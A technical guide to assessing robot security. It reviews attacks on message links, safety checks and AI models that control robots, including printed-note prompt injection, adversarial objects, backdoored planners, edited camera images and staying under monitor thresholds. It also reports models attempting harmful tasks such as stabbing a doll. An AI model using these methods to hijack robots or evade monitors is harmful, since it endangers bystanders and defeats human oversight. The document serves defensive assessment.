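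An attacker who changes a message can easily get past its checksum. Suppose a message gives a distance of 053 centimetres and, as a simple checksum, the sum of its digits, which is 8. If interference turns the 5 into a 7, the digits add up to 10 and the receiver rejects the message. But an attacker who changes the distance to 105 centimetres can also change the checksum to 6, the sum of the new digits. The receiver then adds up the digits, gets 6 and accepts the message. A longer or more complicated checksum has the same weakness, because the method is public and requires no secret key.

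A message authentication code closes this gap with a secret key, much as a signature does. Without the key, the chance of guessing a 128-bit code is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. The message also needs a counter or timestamp, or an attacker could record a valid message and resend it later. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages, but developers have to switch these features on. Even then, an altered driver that holds the key can put a valid code on false data. The assessor therefore has to ask where the keys are and which programs can use them.

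Most monitoring tools for ROS measure how reliably and quickly messages are delivered. *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) describes one that tracks lost messages, delay and throughput, which helps find bottlenecks. The paper proposes a monitor that instead applies rules to the messages themselves. Each rule has a condition and a set of actions, such as switching the robot to a restricted mode. Such a rule could block a speed command above the robot's limit, but it would not catch a false distance of 105 centimetres, because that is a reasonable distance.

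An older experiment shows that a message check can also cause harm when it works as designed. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) placed a computer between a surgeon's console and the RAVEN II, a surgical robot built for research. When they delivered the surgeon's messages in a random order, the robot skipped those that arrived out of sequence, and its arms moved jerkily. Delaying messages was also disruptive. One volunteer who needed 40 seconds to move three rubber blocks took 361 seconds when each message arrived 100 to 500 milliseconds late.

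### Perception and planning

The perception step turns sensor data into a statement about the world, such as "there is a person two metres ahead". An attacker can alter an image or plant hidden behaviour in the perception model without changing the model's output format or interrupting its heartbeat, the regular signal that shows it is running.

The planner usually tests each path for collisions, but only against the robot's own map of its surroundings. If perception has left a person off the map, a path straight through that person passes the test. When a language model plans the task, the goal itself can be false. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports a 2026 demonstration in which a planner with a backdoor replaced "cut apple" with "cut hand", and the robot carried out the plan with a plastic knife and a model hand. A collision check would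 not catch this change, because the knife is supposed to touch something in either task.

### Commands that change after the safety check

A well-designed robot usually checks a command against limits on speed or torque before the command leaves the controller. This check protects people only if the motors receive the same command that passed. Security engineers call the gap between checking a command and using it "time of check to time of use".

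Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, demonstrated the problem on the RAVEN II. The robot's software converts the surgeon's hand movements into motor commands every millisecond, checks them against fixed limits, and then sends them through an interface board to the motors. It also sends a regular "I'm alive" signal to a separate safety processor. If the software finds an unsafe command, it stops sending this signal, and the safety processor puts the robot into an emergency stop.

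The researchers assumed that an attacker had already broken into the hospital network and reached the robot's computer. They altered the motor commands after the software had checked them but before they reached the interface board. The board accepted the altered commands because it did not verify them. The "I'm alive" signal continued because the software had checked only the original, harmless commands. Timing did not reveal the attack either, because the alteration lengthened the average time for sending a command only from 1.3 to 3.6 microseconds, in a cycle that allows 1,000.

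The arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. The researchers consulted surgeons, who considered a jump of more than one millimetre in that time unsafe. The robot went into an emergency stop only after the arms had jumped, and in a few cases the jump broke the cables that move the arms. A log of such an event would show the safety system responding correctly to a sudden fault.

In simulation, the controller's normal corrections cancelled out small errors in the motor commands unless they lasted longer than about 64 milliseconds. Larger errors could cause harm sooner. Across 1,361 simulated runs with altered motor commands, the robot's existing checks detected 81.0% of the harmful cases. A detector that used a model of the arm to predict each command's effect caught 99.8%, and could do so before the arm moved. However, it raised false alarms in 11.8% of harmless cases, compared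 with 4.6% for the existing checks.

The earlier experiment by Bonaci and colleagues used the same type of robot, but they altered the surgeon's messages on the network, before the software's safety check. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, the software detected that the motor commands were too strong and stopped the robot. The same kind of check failed when false data entered after it. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend placing the final check as close to the motors as possible, in hardware that is harder to reach than the control software. This is sound advice, but the small processor on the RAVEN II's interface board might be too slow to run their model in time, and they suggest adding a separate trusted module.

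A check beside the motors does not protect the encoder readings sent back to the controller. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) points out that monitors which read only the commands cannot detect false data on this return path. When no surgeon is watching the robot, false readings are more worrying than false commands because the controller acts on the readings directly.

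### An industrial arm with a working heartbeat

In 2017, Quarta and colleagues ran laboratory experiments on an ABB IRB 140 arm that show how little a heartbeat signal between two working components can reveal. The arm carries up to six kilograms and works inside a cage. A main computer plans its movements, and an axis computer drives the motors and reads the joint positions. A separate safety board, built mostly from relays and circuits that users cannot reprogram, blocks the robot when it detects a dangerous condition.

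The main computer and the safety board exchange a heartbeat. It carries the state of the motors (on or off), the state of the emergency stop and the operating mode (automatic or one of two manual modes). A valid heartbeat shows that the link works and that both sides have this information. It doesn't include the arm's position, how accurately the arm follows its path or what the operator's screen shows.

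Halving the control setting moved the tool off its line by less than two millimetres, an error that would stay within a five-millimetre limit on the tool's path but could exceed a one-millimetre limit. The researchers took the measurements from the controller's own position data, using a diagnostic function that they switched on. An assessor could have found the error by comparing the recorded path with a known good one.

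The false "motors off" display involved a different link. The arm's hand-held control unit, or pendant, loaded its software from the main computer without verifying who had produced it, so the researchers could change what the screen showed. They did not need to falsify the heartbeat, and the safety board could hold the correct state while the operator read the wrong one.

A lamp wired directly to the motor circuit would have shown that the screen was wrong. Quarta and colleagues similarly suggest a hard-wired switch that the operator must press before any critical change of state. They were more concerned about YuMi, an ABB robot that works beside people without a cage and changes between manual and automatic mode in software. Its code suggested that an attacker could change the mode without the operator, but they had no YuMi to test this on.

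ABB has since fixed most of the flaws, so the experiment is weak evidence about the security of a current ABB arm. An assessor can still apply its method to any robot by listing exactly what each heartbeat contains and comparing the list with the limits the robot must stay within.

### How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

The ABB experiments affected one machine, but robots of the same model usually run the same software and sometimes share secrets such as encryption keys. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a group of flaws in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Owners set up Wi-Fi on these robots over an encrypted Bluetooth link. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) explains that every unit used the same key, so anyone who obtained it from one robot had it for all of them. With the key, a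 person within Bluetooth range could use another flaw to take full control of the robot's computer.

The flaws affected every Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robot running the firmware of the time, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official disclosure of one of the flaws. The Go2 and B2 walk on four legs and the G1 and H1 are humanoids, but all of them run firmware derived from the same code, according to an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers also warned that an infected robot could search for others within range and take them over without any action by a user.

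An assessor should read the table differently when an attacker fully controls the main computer, because the attacker is no longer limited to a single link and can alter a driver, a planner and a status report together so that they agree. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that messages between programs inside the G1 were unencrypted, even though they described its security design as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

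Unitree was slow to fix the flaws. According to AHA!, Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that a fix might take years. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw it had disclosed.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new security flaws in Unitree's G1 robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Laflamme tested an attack's spread from robot to robot, but with only two robots in one room. By then, Unitree had fixed a fault in its cloud service that gave any account holder the key to any G1. The flaws in the robot itself affect firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.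 The Hacker News, in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), could not confirm any release that fixes them.

An attacker can reach only nearby robots over Bluetooth, but can reach distant ones through a cloud service. In 2025, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, hosted a talk by researchers who had used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues that fleet consoles and update channels are more attractive targets than single robots, for the same reason that operators like them. ESET has an interest in this argument because it sells protection for such systems, but the Unitree cases support his view.

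Someone assessing a fleet needs to know whether each robot has its own key, what an attacker could access with a stolen key, and who can send an update to every robot at once. Testing whether the keys differ requires at least two robots to compare.

### Confirmed incidents and demonstrations

In nearly all the cases above, researchers attacked their own equipment or a robot made available for the purpose. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible under stated conditions, but not how often attacks occur.

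There are confirmed attacks on other people's robots. In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes, according to 24 Канал's *Хакери зламали пилососи випадкових людей і змусили їх викрикувати расистські фрази*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by ABC News. The attackers steered the vacuums and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, and in Los Angeles one vacuum chased a dog. The owners noticed because the attackers made so much noise, and one owner said silent spying would have been far worse.

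In February 2026, an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to about 6,700 DJI robot vacuums around the world while trying to steer one with a games controller. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that the access included live video, floor plans and full remote control. DJI's servers did not properly restrict who could reach which machine. Azdoufal reported the flaw, and DJI released updates. The incident involved strangers' robots outside a laboratory, but SlashGear describes no dangerous movement.

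TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a 2026 vulnerability in the software of Universal Robots, whose arms often work beside people. Anyone able to reach a particular service on the robot's network could run commands on its controller without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but when it became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it. The company has released a fix.

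None of these 2026 reports describes an attacker making a robot move dangerously. This is mildly reassuring, and may be partly because many of the demonstrations required equipment and preparation. But an attack that leaves every health check normal is also unlikely to be recorded as one. Alemzadeh and colleagues make this point about robotic surgery, where accidental faults have already caused sudden movements, torn tissue and bleeding. A deliberate movement of the same kind would look much like one of those faults, and an investigator with only the robot's own logs might be unable to tell them apart.

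## Testing the AI model with manipulated inputs

Tracing the data shows an assessor where false images or instructions could reach the AI model. To find out what the robot would then do, the assessor has to run the model on altered inputs and record the robot's actions, because a model's behaviour, unlike a speed limit, cannot be looked up in a settings file.

### How images and instructions become motion

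A vision-language-action model is an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that modern vision-language-action models share. A visual encoder divides each image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model combines these numbers with the instruction and, in some systems, with the robot's joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the robot.

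A command can be as short as seven numbers: three to change the hand's position, three to change its rotation and one to open or close the gripper. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new image and the model runs again. Some models produce a whole sequence of movements from one image, which makes the motion smoother. But if the robot carries out 25 movements from one image at 50 movements a second, it relies on that image for half a second, and a false image can affect all 25 movements.

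Developers mostly train these models by imitation. People guide a robot through many tasks, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable. The trained model computes the probability π(*a* | *o*, *l*) of each action *a* from the observations *o* and the instruction *l*, whether or not the observations are true.

A language-model planner works at a higher level, turning a request to cut an apple into steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the board, picking up the knife and cutting. Other software turns each step into movement. Anthropic tested general-purpose AI models on several kinds of robot and found that with the hardest ones to control, particularly humanoids, the models make progress only when a separately trained model handles the low-level motion. An assessor of such a robot has to test both models, because the planner can choose a harmful step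 and the lower-level model can carry out a harmless step dangerously.

### Why response time, confidence and test scores stay normal

A vision-language-action model does about the same amount of calculation for every image of a given size, so an altered image takes no longer to process. A planner's response time depends more on the length of its answer, but an unsafe answer such as "cut hand" is no longer than a safe one such as "cut apple".

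A model's confidence does not measure whether the image it receives matches the scene. Some models score a list of possible movements for the image supplied and convert the scores into probabilities. If two options score 5 and 1, the usual formula gives the first a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or about 98%. If an altered image swaps the two scores, the wrong movement gets the same 98%. Other models output positions directly, without probabilities.

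Ordinary test scores can also miss a flaw that only certain inputs trigger. Suppose a model completes 950 of 1,000 household tasks but would swing the robot's arm sideways whenever a particular patterned ball is in view. If the ball appears in none of the 1,000 scenes, the model scores 95% whether or not it has this flaw.

### Altered scenes and objects

An attacker can alter a scene by adding an object designed to disrupt the model. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ball of three-centimetre radius and a specially designed surface, placed in view of two models that control a two-armed robot. In simulations of 13 tasks, the ball reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9%. In the hardest scenes, which had random lighting and clutter, success fell to about 2%. The researchers also tried the ball on a real two-armed robot and report that 81.4% to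 82.2% of the effect carried over.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) limited what the attacker could observe. They designed a flat patterned patch using only the first 40 steps of tasks that could run for 220 to 520 steps, then left it unchanged for the rest. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 71.7% to 89.7% of runs, depending on the group of tasks.

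These numbers show that the models are fragile, but they are poor evidence of danger to people. Wang and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attack, so a robot that stops with its gripper in the air counts the same as one that hits a bystander. Yang and colleagues measure task success, which has the same limitation. Their second measure is closer to a safety limit. It averages the distance between the hand's paths with and without the ball, then divides by the straight-line distance from start to finish. A score of 0.2 on a half-metre movement means an average deviation of ten centimetres. But an average can hide a brief swing of 40 centimetres, so an assessor should also record the largest deviation in centimetres.

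In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe actions directly. They added one object to each simulated scene, where the robot's hand was likely to pass, grip or shake, and kept the instruction the same. The robot could still complete the task safely. Across six models, it committed the unsafe act the researchers were looking for in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. Most of these acts happened while the robot was working on its task, and only a small fraction happened when it was no longer doing the task at all.

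The results of that study should make an assessor wary of treating competence as safety. OpenVLA, the model with the lowest rate of unsafe acts, also did poorly in normal scenes, where it completed only 53.7% of one set of long tasks. The other five models did better in normal scenes but acted unsafely in an average of 92.1% of runs. The researchers measured these unsafe rates with an object whose position they adjusted up to ten times until it caused trouble. The rates would probably be much lower for an object that someone happened to leave on the table.

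### Misleading text in view

Models that can read may treat words in a scene as instructions. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They took overhead photographs of a real workspace containing three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. Each model received a photograph and an instruction, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan. The researchers used 20 misleading notes, one harmless note, three layouts and three instructions. They ran every combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

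The misleading notes worked in 27.0% of trials on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note, which wished the reader a nice day, never produced a wrong placement. This control rules out the explanation that any piece of paper on the table confuses the models.

The average success rate across all the notes understates the risk, because an attacker would choose one that works reliably. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that posed as a message from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the instruction, and some of them worked every time.

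More detailed instructions did not help either. When the instruction spelled out the whole sorting rule, the success rate of notes proposing a different rule rose from zero to 38% on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note, so an investigator can search any saved explanations for such mentions.

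The study used still photographs rather than a moving robot, and the mistake it tested for, putting a banana in the wrong basket, is harmless. All three models are also well behind current ones, so the percentages are a weak guide to how a robot sold today would behave. The test is still easy to repeat with a newer model and a more dangerous task.

In the CHAI study, Alvaro Cardenas of UC Santa Cruz and colleagues optimised both the wording and the appearance of signs. In one test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. A sign on the crowded roof led to the wrong choice 68.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. The rate rose to 92% in a closed-loop simulation, where each movement changes the next camera image. Tests on single images can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate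 it. The signs also worked on a small robotic car under different lighting, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026).

### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker plants it in advance by tampering with the model or its training data, and can design it so that the model still passes tests. The patterned ball and the printed note instead exploit weaknesses that the developer left by accident.

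*BadVLA* (2025) describes an early backdoor for vision-language-action models. Its method includes a training stage on clean data to preserve normal task performance. *AttackVLA* (2025), which compares attacks on these models, explains that BadVLA's trigger can be a digital change to the image or a physical object, and that it disrupts the robot's movements. Another backdoor in the comparison, TabVLA, makes the robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appears. Opening the gripper is a single valid command, but it is dangerous when the robot is holding a five-kilogram load over someone's foot.

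GoBA (2025) used everyday objects, such as a coffee mug, as triggers, so an inspector looking through the robot's camera would see an ordinary scene. The Robot Report, in an article that also promotes a commercial testing tool, gives the attack's success rate as 97%, with no loss of performance on clean inputs.

Researchers at Binghamton University put a backdoor in a language-model planner instead. They used this attack, *MuTRAP* (2025), in the demonstration with the plastic knife and the model hand, which they presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, the team compromised the model so that a meaningless two-letter word would activate the backdoor. The robot cut an apple when a user asked it to bring the apple to the cutting board and cut it, but when the user added the two letters to the same request, the planner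 redirected the robot to the hand.

The experiment shows that one short word can change the target of an action while the rest of the plan stays ordinary. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a compromised model into a real product. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers such an attack practical because many robotics companies use models trained by others. An assessor should therefore ask who trained the model, who fine-tuned it and on whose data. A signature on the model file is not enough, because it is still valid if the backdoor was there before signing.

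### RoboCurve's experiment and its 27% baseline

Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes RoboSpoof, an experiment announced in November 2026 by RoboCurve, a US company that evaluates robots. Five AI models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each controlled a pair of robot arms using images from three cameras. The five tasks were stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals and pouring a drink that was really bleach.

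Each model attempted each task 12 times with the original images, 12 times with blurred ones and 12 times with images that AI had edited to look harmless. In the edited images the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks. That makes 300 runs for each kind of image and 900 in all. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする* (2026) gives the counts:

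| Images | Runs with an unsafe attempt | Share of 300 | Increase over original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 27% | – |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% | 61 percentage points |
| Edited | 291 | 97% | 70 percentage points |

The 97% makes the better headline, but the 27% determines how much of it the editing can explain. If the models would have made 81 attempts anyway, the editing accounts for about 210 of the 291, or 72%. The same arithmetic applies after an accident. Finding that someone had edited the images would not prove that the editing caused the harm, because on these figures roughly one unsafe attempt in four would have happened without it. (This assumes that editing never prevents an attempt that would otherwise have happened.)

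The baseline also has to come from the same robot, model, tasks and wording. In September 2026, RoboCurve published RoboHarm, a test with unaltered images and a partly different set of tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the harmful task in 80 of 100 runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 97 of 100. On the four tasks without the doll, the two models together made the attempt in 158 of 160 runs, so edited images could have added at most two attempts. Such a small increase could be mistaken for resistance to manipulation, although the models attempted nearly all of these runs without being manipulated.

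An average can also hide large differences between models and between tasks. In RoboHarm, Fable refused the doll task all 20 times and never refused the other four tasks. RoboSpoof's 27% average could similarly combine tasks that a model always refuses with tasks that it always attempts, so an assessor should look at each of the 25 combinations of model and task.

I think the blurred images are the more worrying result for an ordinary workplace, because grease on the lens can blur an image even if nobody attacks the robot. To edit the images and replace a doll with an apple, an attacker would need control of the camera's software or its data link.

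RoboSpoof is a limited test of manipulation because the researchers gave the models a dangerous instruction from the start. It measures how often false images get a model to follow an instruction it would otherwise refuse, not how often they turn a harmless request into a harmful act. Stabbing what looks like an apple is also a reasonable response to the image, so better judgement in the model would not help much. The protection has to come from another source of information about the object.

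### Running the test

An unsafe action here is any action that breaches the limits already set for the robot. The unsafe-action rate is the share of valid runs with at least one unsafe action, whether or not the robot finishes the task.

The assessor first runs the robot on clean inputs, then repeats the runs with the same starting positions and instructions, changing only the input under test. A third set of runs uses a harmless change, such as a plain ball in place of the patterned one, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of any extra object on the table.

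These illustrative results show why unsafe actions need a separate count:

| 300 runs each | Finished, safe | Finished, unsafe | Not finished, safe | Not finished, unsafe | Task success | Unsafe-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scene | 270 | 3 | 24 | 3 | 91% | 2% |
| Patterned ball | 60 | 0 | 234 | 6 | 20% | 2% |
| Glass in the arm's path | 210 | 60 | 24 | 6 | 90% | 22% |

The ball sharply reduces task success without making the robot more dangerous, while the glass barely affects task success but raises the unsafe-action rate elevenfold. A test that recorded only task success would wrongly rank the ball as the more dangerous of the two.

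Refusals also need their own column. In RoboHarm, Ai2's MolmoAct2 completed only 6 of the 71 harmful tasks it attempted, but it has no way to refuse in words, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. Its low score reflects clumsiness, and a more skilful version could be more dangerous. Equipment faults can also distort the count. An overheated arm ended 25 of the 300 RoboHarm runs, and RoboCurve scored 22 of those as failed attempts. Leaving out the overheated runs raises Astra's completion rate from 61.9% to 64.5%. The change is small, but the assessor should decide how to score such runs before seeing the results.

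Assessors test in simulation before hardware because it costs less and nobody can get hurt. They can try thousands of object positions, notes and lighting conditions overnight, then repeat the worst ones on a real robot with a doll, a blunt tool and nobody within reach. The simulated rates need to be checked against hardware results. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al.) used edited images to predict how well robots would cope with changed surroundings, and compared the predictions with more than 500 hardware trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of just under 0.19, which is accurate enough to choose which conditions to test first but far too coarse to support a claim that a robot acts unsafely less than once in 100 runs. The study also covered only changes in the environment, not deliberate attacks.

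Astra's hardware runs on the doll task took a median of 107 seconds. At that rate, 300 runs would take about nine hours, not counting time to reset the scene or let the arm cool.

### What 300 runs without an unsafe action can show

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent runs and does nothing unsafe. If its true unsafe-action rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

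*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The bound is about three divided by the number of runs when no run produces an unsafe action. One unsafe action in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Even the 1% bound is modest protection, because a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day could still average ten unsafe actions daily.

The runs also have to be independent. Twelve repeats of the same scene tend to produce similar results, so they give less information than 12 different scenes. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per scene and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 scenes, 12 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 46 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 6%. If the model gives exactly the same output every time, 300 repeats of one scene count as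 a single observation.

As with the object-recognition trials, the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as in the test. Suppose a backdoor always causes an unsafe action when a certain mug is in view, and that mug appears in one in 10,000 ordinary scenes. The chance that it appears in any of 300 test runs is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%, so the compromised model passes the test about 97% of the time. An attacker who chooses the scene instead of leaving it to chance can put the mug on the table and cause an unsafe action every time.

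Testing more triggers helps only when the possibilities are few. An assessor could append all 676 two-letter combinations to an instruction in an afternoon. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all at one per second would take about four million years. Physical triggers are even harder to list because objects vary in colour, position and angle. An assessor who tests 200 objects and sees no unsafe action can report that result, but cannot conclude that the model has no backdoor.

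### How well the defences work

Samarakoon and colleagues measured three defences against their printed notes. The first told the model to ignore any text in the scene. The second sent the image, the instruction and the proposed plan back to the same model in a separate query and asked whether the plan followed the instruction. The third found the text in the image and covered it before the model received it. The table gives the share of trials in which the misleading notes still worked:

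| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 6.7% for GPT-4o understates the risk, because two of the notes still worked every time with one of the instructions, and an attacker needs only one note that works. Covering the text stopped all 5,400 attacks, but those came from 20 notes. If each note counts as one observation, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar notes that could get through is about 14%. Covering the text also removes words that the robot may need. For example, a household robot that cannot read "bleach" on a bottle loses one of its best ways to avoid pouring bleach into a glass.

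*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Binghamton team's defence against backdoors, in which a language model judges a robot's task plan. The model checks each step in turn, keeping track of what earlier steps have changed. For example, putting a cardboard box in the rubbish is usually harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. The researchers tested several language models as judges, on harmless plans and on malicious ones that hid the harm to varying degrees. Shiqi Zhang, one of the team, calls the system "reasonably accurate". An assessor would need to know how often the particular judge in use misses attacks, especially in the best-hidden plans.

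A judge of this kind is likely to catch "cut hand", because the harm is visible in the plan. It is much less likely to catch the same action if a false image makes the planner label the hand as an apple, because the plan then reads "cut apple". A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements may produce no written plan to judge.

Zhang and colleagues built a guard for that kind of model that monitors its internal calculations for signs of an unsafe action and intervenes while the robot is moving. In simulation, the guard cut the rate of unsafe runs by up to 59.5%, with a modest effect on normal work. That reduction is useful, but many unsafe runs still get through, so the guard can't be the only protection for someone whose hand is near a robot's blade. The researchers also built it with data from their own attacks, so an assessor should test it on attacks that weren't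 used to develop it.

A guard can look excellent simply by stopping the robot all the time. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests guards on 1,200 robot-view video scenarios, including routine activity that only looks alarming and could trigger a needless stop. An assessor should report missed unsafe actions and needless stops side by side, because staff who lose half an hour a day to false stops will be tempted to switch the guard off.

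All these defences rely on software to interpret an image, a sentence or a plan, and an attacker can look for inputs that mislead the defences too. A physical limit, such as the cutting-tray switch, does not depend on that interpretation, so it works against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found, provided the compromised software cannot override the switch.

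## Measuring how far the robot can deviate before an alarm

A physics-based monitor checks whether a robot's sensor readings match the motion its commands should have produced, whereas a guard on an AI model checks images or plans. For example, a wheeled robot commanded to drive at half a metre per second should move five centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the sensors show eight centimetres, something is wrong with the command, the wheels, the sensors or the prediction.

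Such a monitor has to tolerate small differences, because wheels slip and sensors are noisy. An attacker can hide false data within that tolerance, so the assessor has to measure how far the robot can stray before the monitor raises an alarm, and whether that is further than the safety limits allow.

### Two tests of the residual

At each step, the monitor uses a model of the robot to predict the next reading from the latest reading and command. When the next reading arrives, the monitor subtracts the prediction from it to get the residual, *r*. Engineers can derive the model from the laws of physics or fit it to recordings of normal operation.

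The simplest test looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm when

|*r*| > τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. This catches sudden jumps, but it ignores a long run of residuals that all fall just below the threshold.

A cumulative test adds the residuals up. It keeps a running total *S*, which it updates with every reading,

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − δ),

and raises an alarm when *S* > τ. Here *k* numbers the readings, and *S* starts at zero and returns to zero after an alarm. Engineers set the allowance δ above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that *S* keeps falling back towards zero. The threshold τ has its own value in each test.

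Suppose δ is 2 millimetres, the cumulative threshold is 10 millimetres, and false data produces a residual of 4 millimetres at every reading. *S* then grows by 2 millimetres each time and passes the threshold at the sixth reading. A single-reading test with a threshold of 5 millimetres would never raise an alarm.

### The pump that reported itself off

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared the two tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds hydrochloric acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. The researchers made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. The pump's reports therefore matched the controller's commands while the acid kept flowing. But the pH kept falling when the model predicted a rise. The cumulative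 test raised an alarm and the single-reading test did not, although the researchers had set both to a false-alarm probability of 1%.

This attack was not designed to avoid the monitor. Urbina and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always keeps the false data small enough to avoid an alarm. Against that attacker, every monitor has a detection rate of 0% by definition, so detection rates cannot show which monitor is better.

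The researchers measured the worst undetected deviation, which is the farthest an attacker can push a chosen quantity in a given time without raising an alarm. They plotted it against the expected time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one permits less deviation.

They applied the measure to a tank whose level sensor reported a slower rise than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so a hidden error of 0.3 metres is enough to cause a spill. They found a setting for the cumulative test that kept the error below 0.3 metres and gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The single-reading test could prevent a spill only at settings that produced many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation,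 which would contain only about three false alarms at that rate.

A more accurate model also slowed the attacker. In the acid stage, when the monitor used a linear model, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5, where the water damages the plant's filters, in less than three minutes. With the most detailed model the researchers tried, it took more than five minutes, but no model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely.

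How far an attacker can push a system without raising an alarm also depends on the type of controller. Urbina and colleagues simulated hidden attacks on a power grid's frequency. A controller that responds to accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of false commands, though the frequency could still swing widely for a short time. The same controller gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because it corrected an error that did not exist. An assessor who tests only false commands could therefore underestimate how far the system can deviate.

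The quantity to track for a robot is one that already has a safety limit, such as its distance from a person. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson, 2018) calculates the probability that a critical quantity leaves its safe range while the residuals remain statistically close to normal. A probability suits a noisy system because chance alone sometimes pushes the quantity past its limit.

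### How far a mobile robot can drift

Suppose a mobile robot reports its position ten times a second. The monitor predicts each position by taking the previous reading and adding the distance the robot should have covered since then. If the previous reading was false, the prediction starts from the false position, so the residual contains only the error added since that reading.

If the alarm threshold for a single reading is 5 millimetres, an attacker who controls the readings can add 5 millimetres of error to each one without the residual exceeding the threshold. At ten readings per second, the hidden drift is 50 millimetres per second, or 3 metres in a minute.

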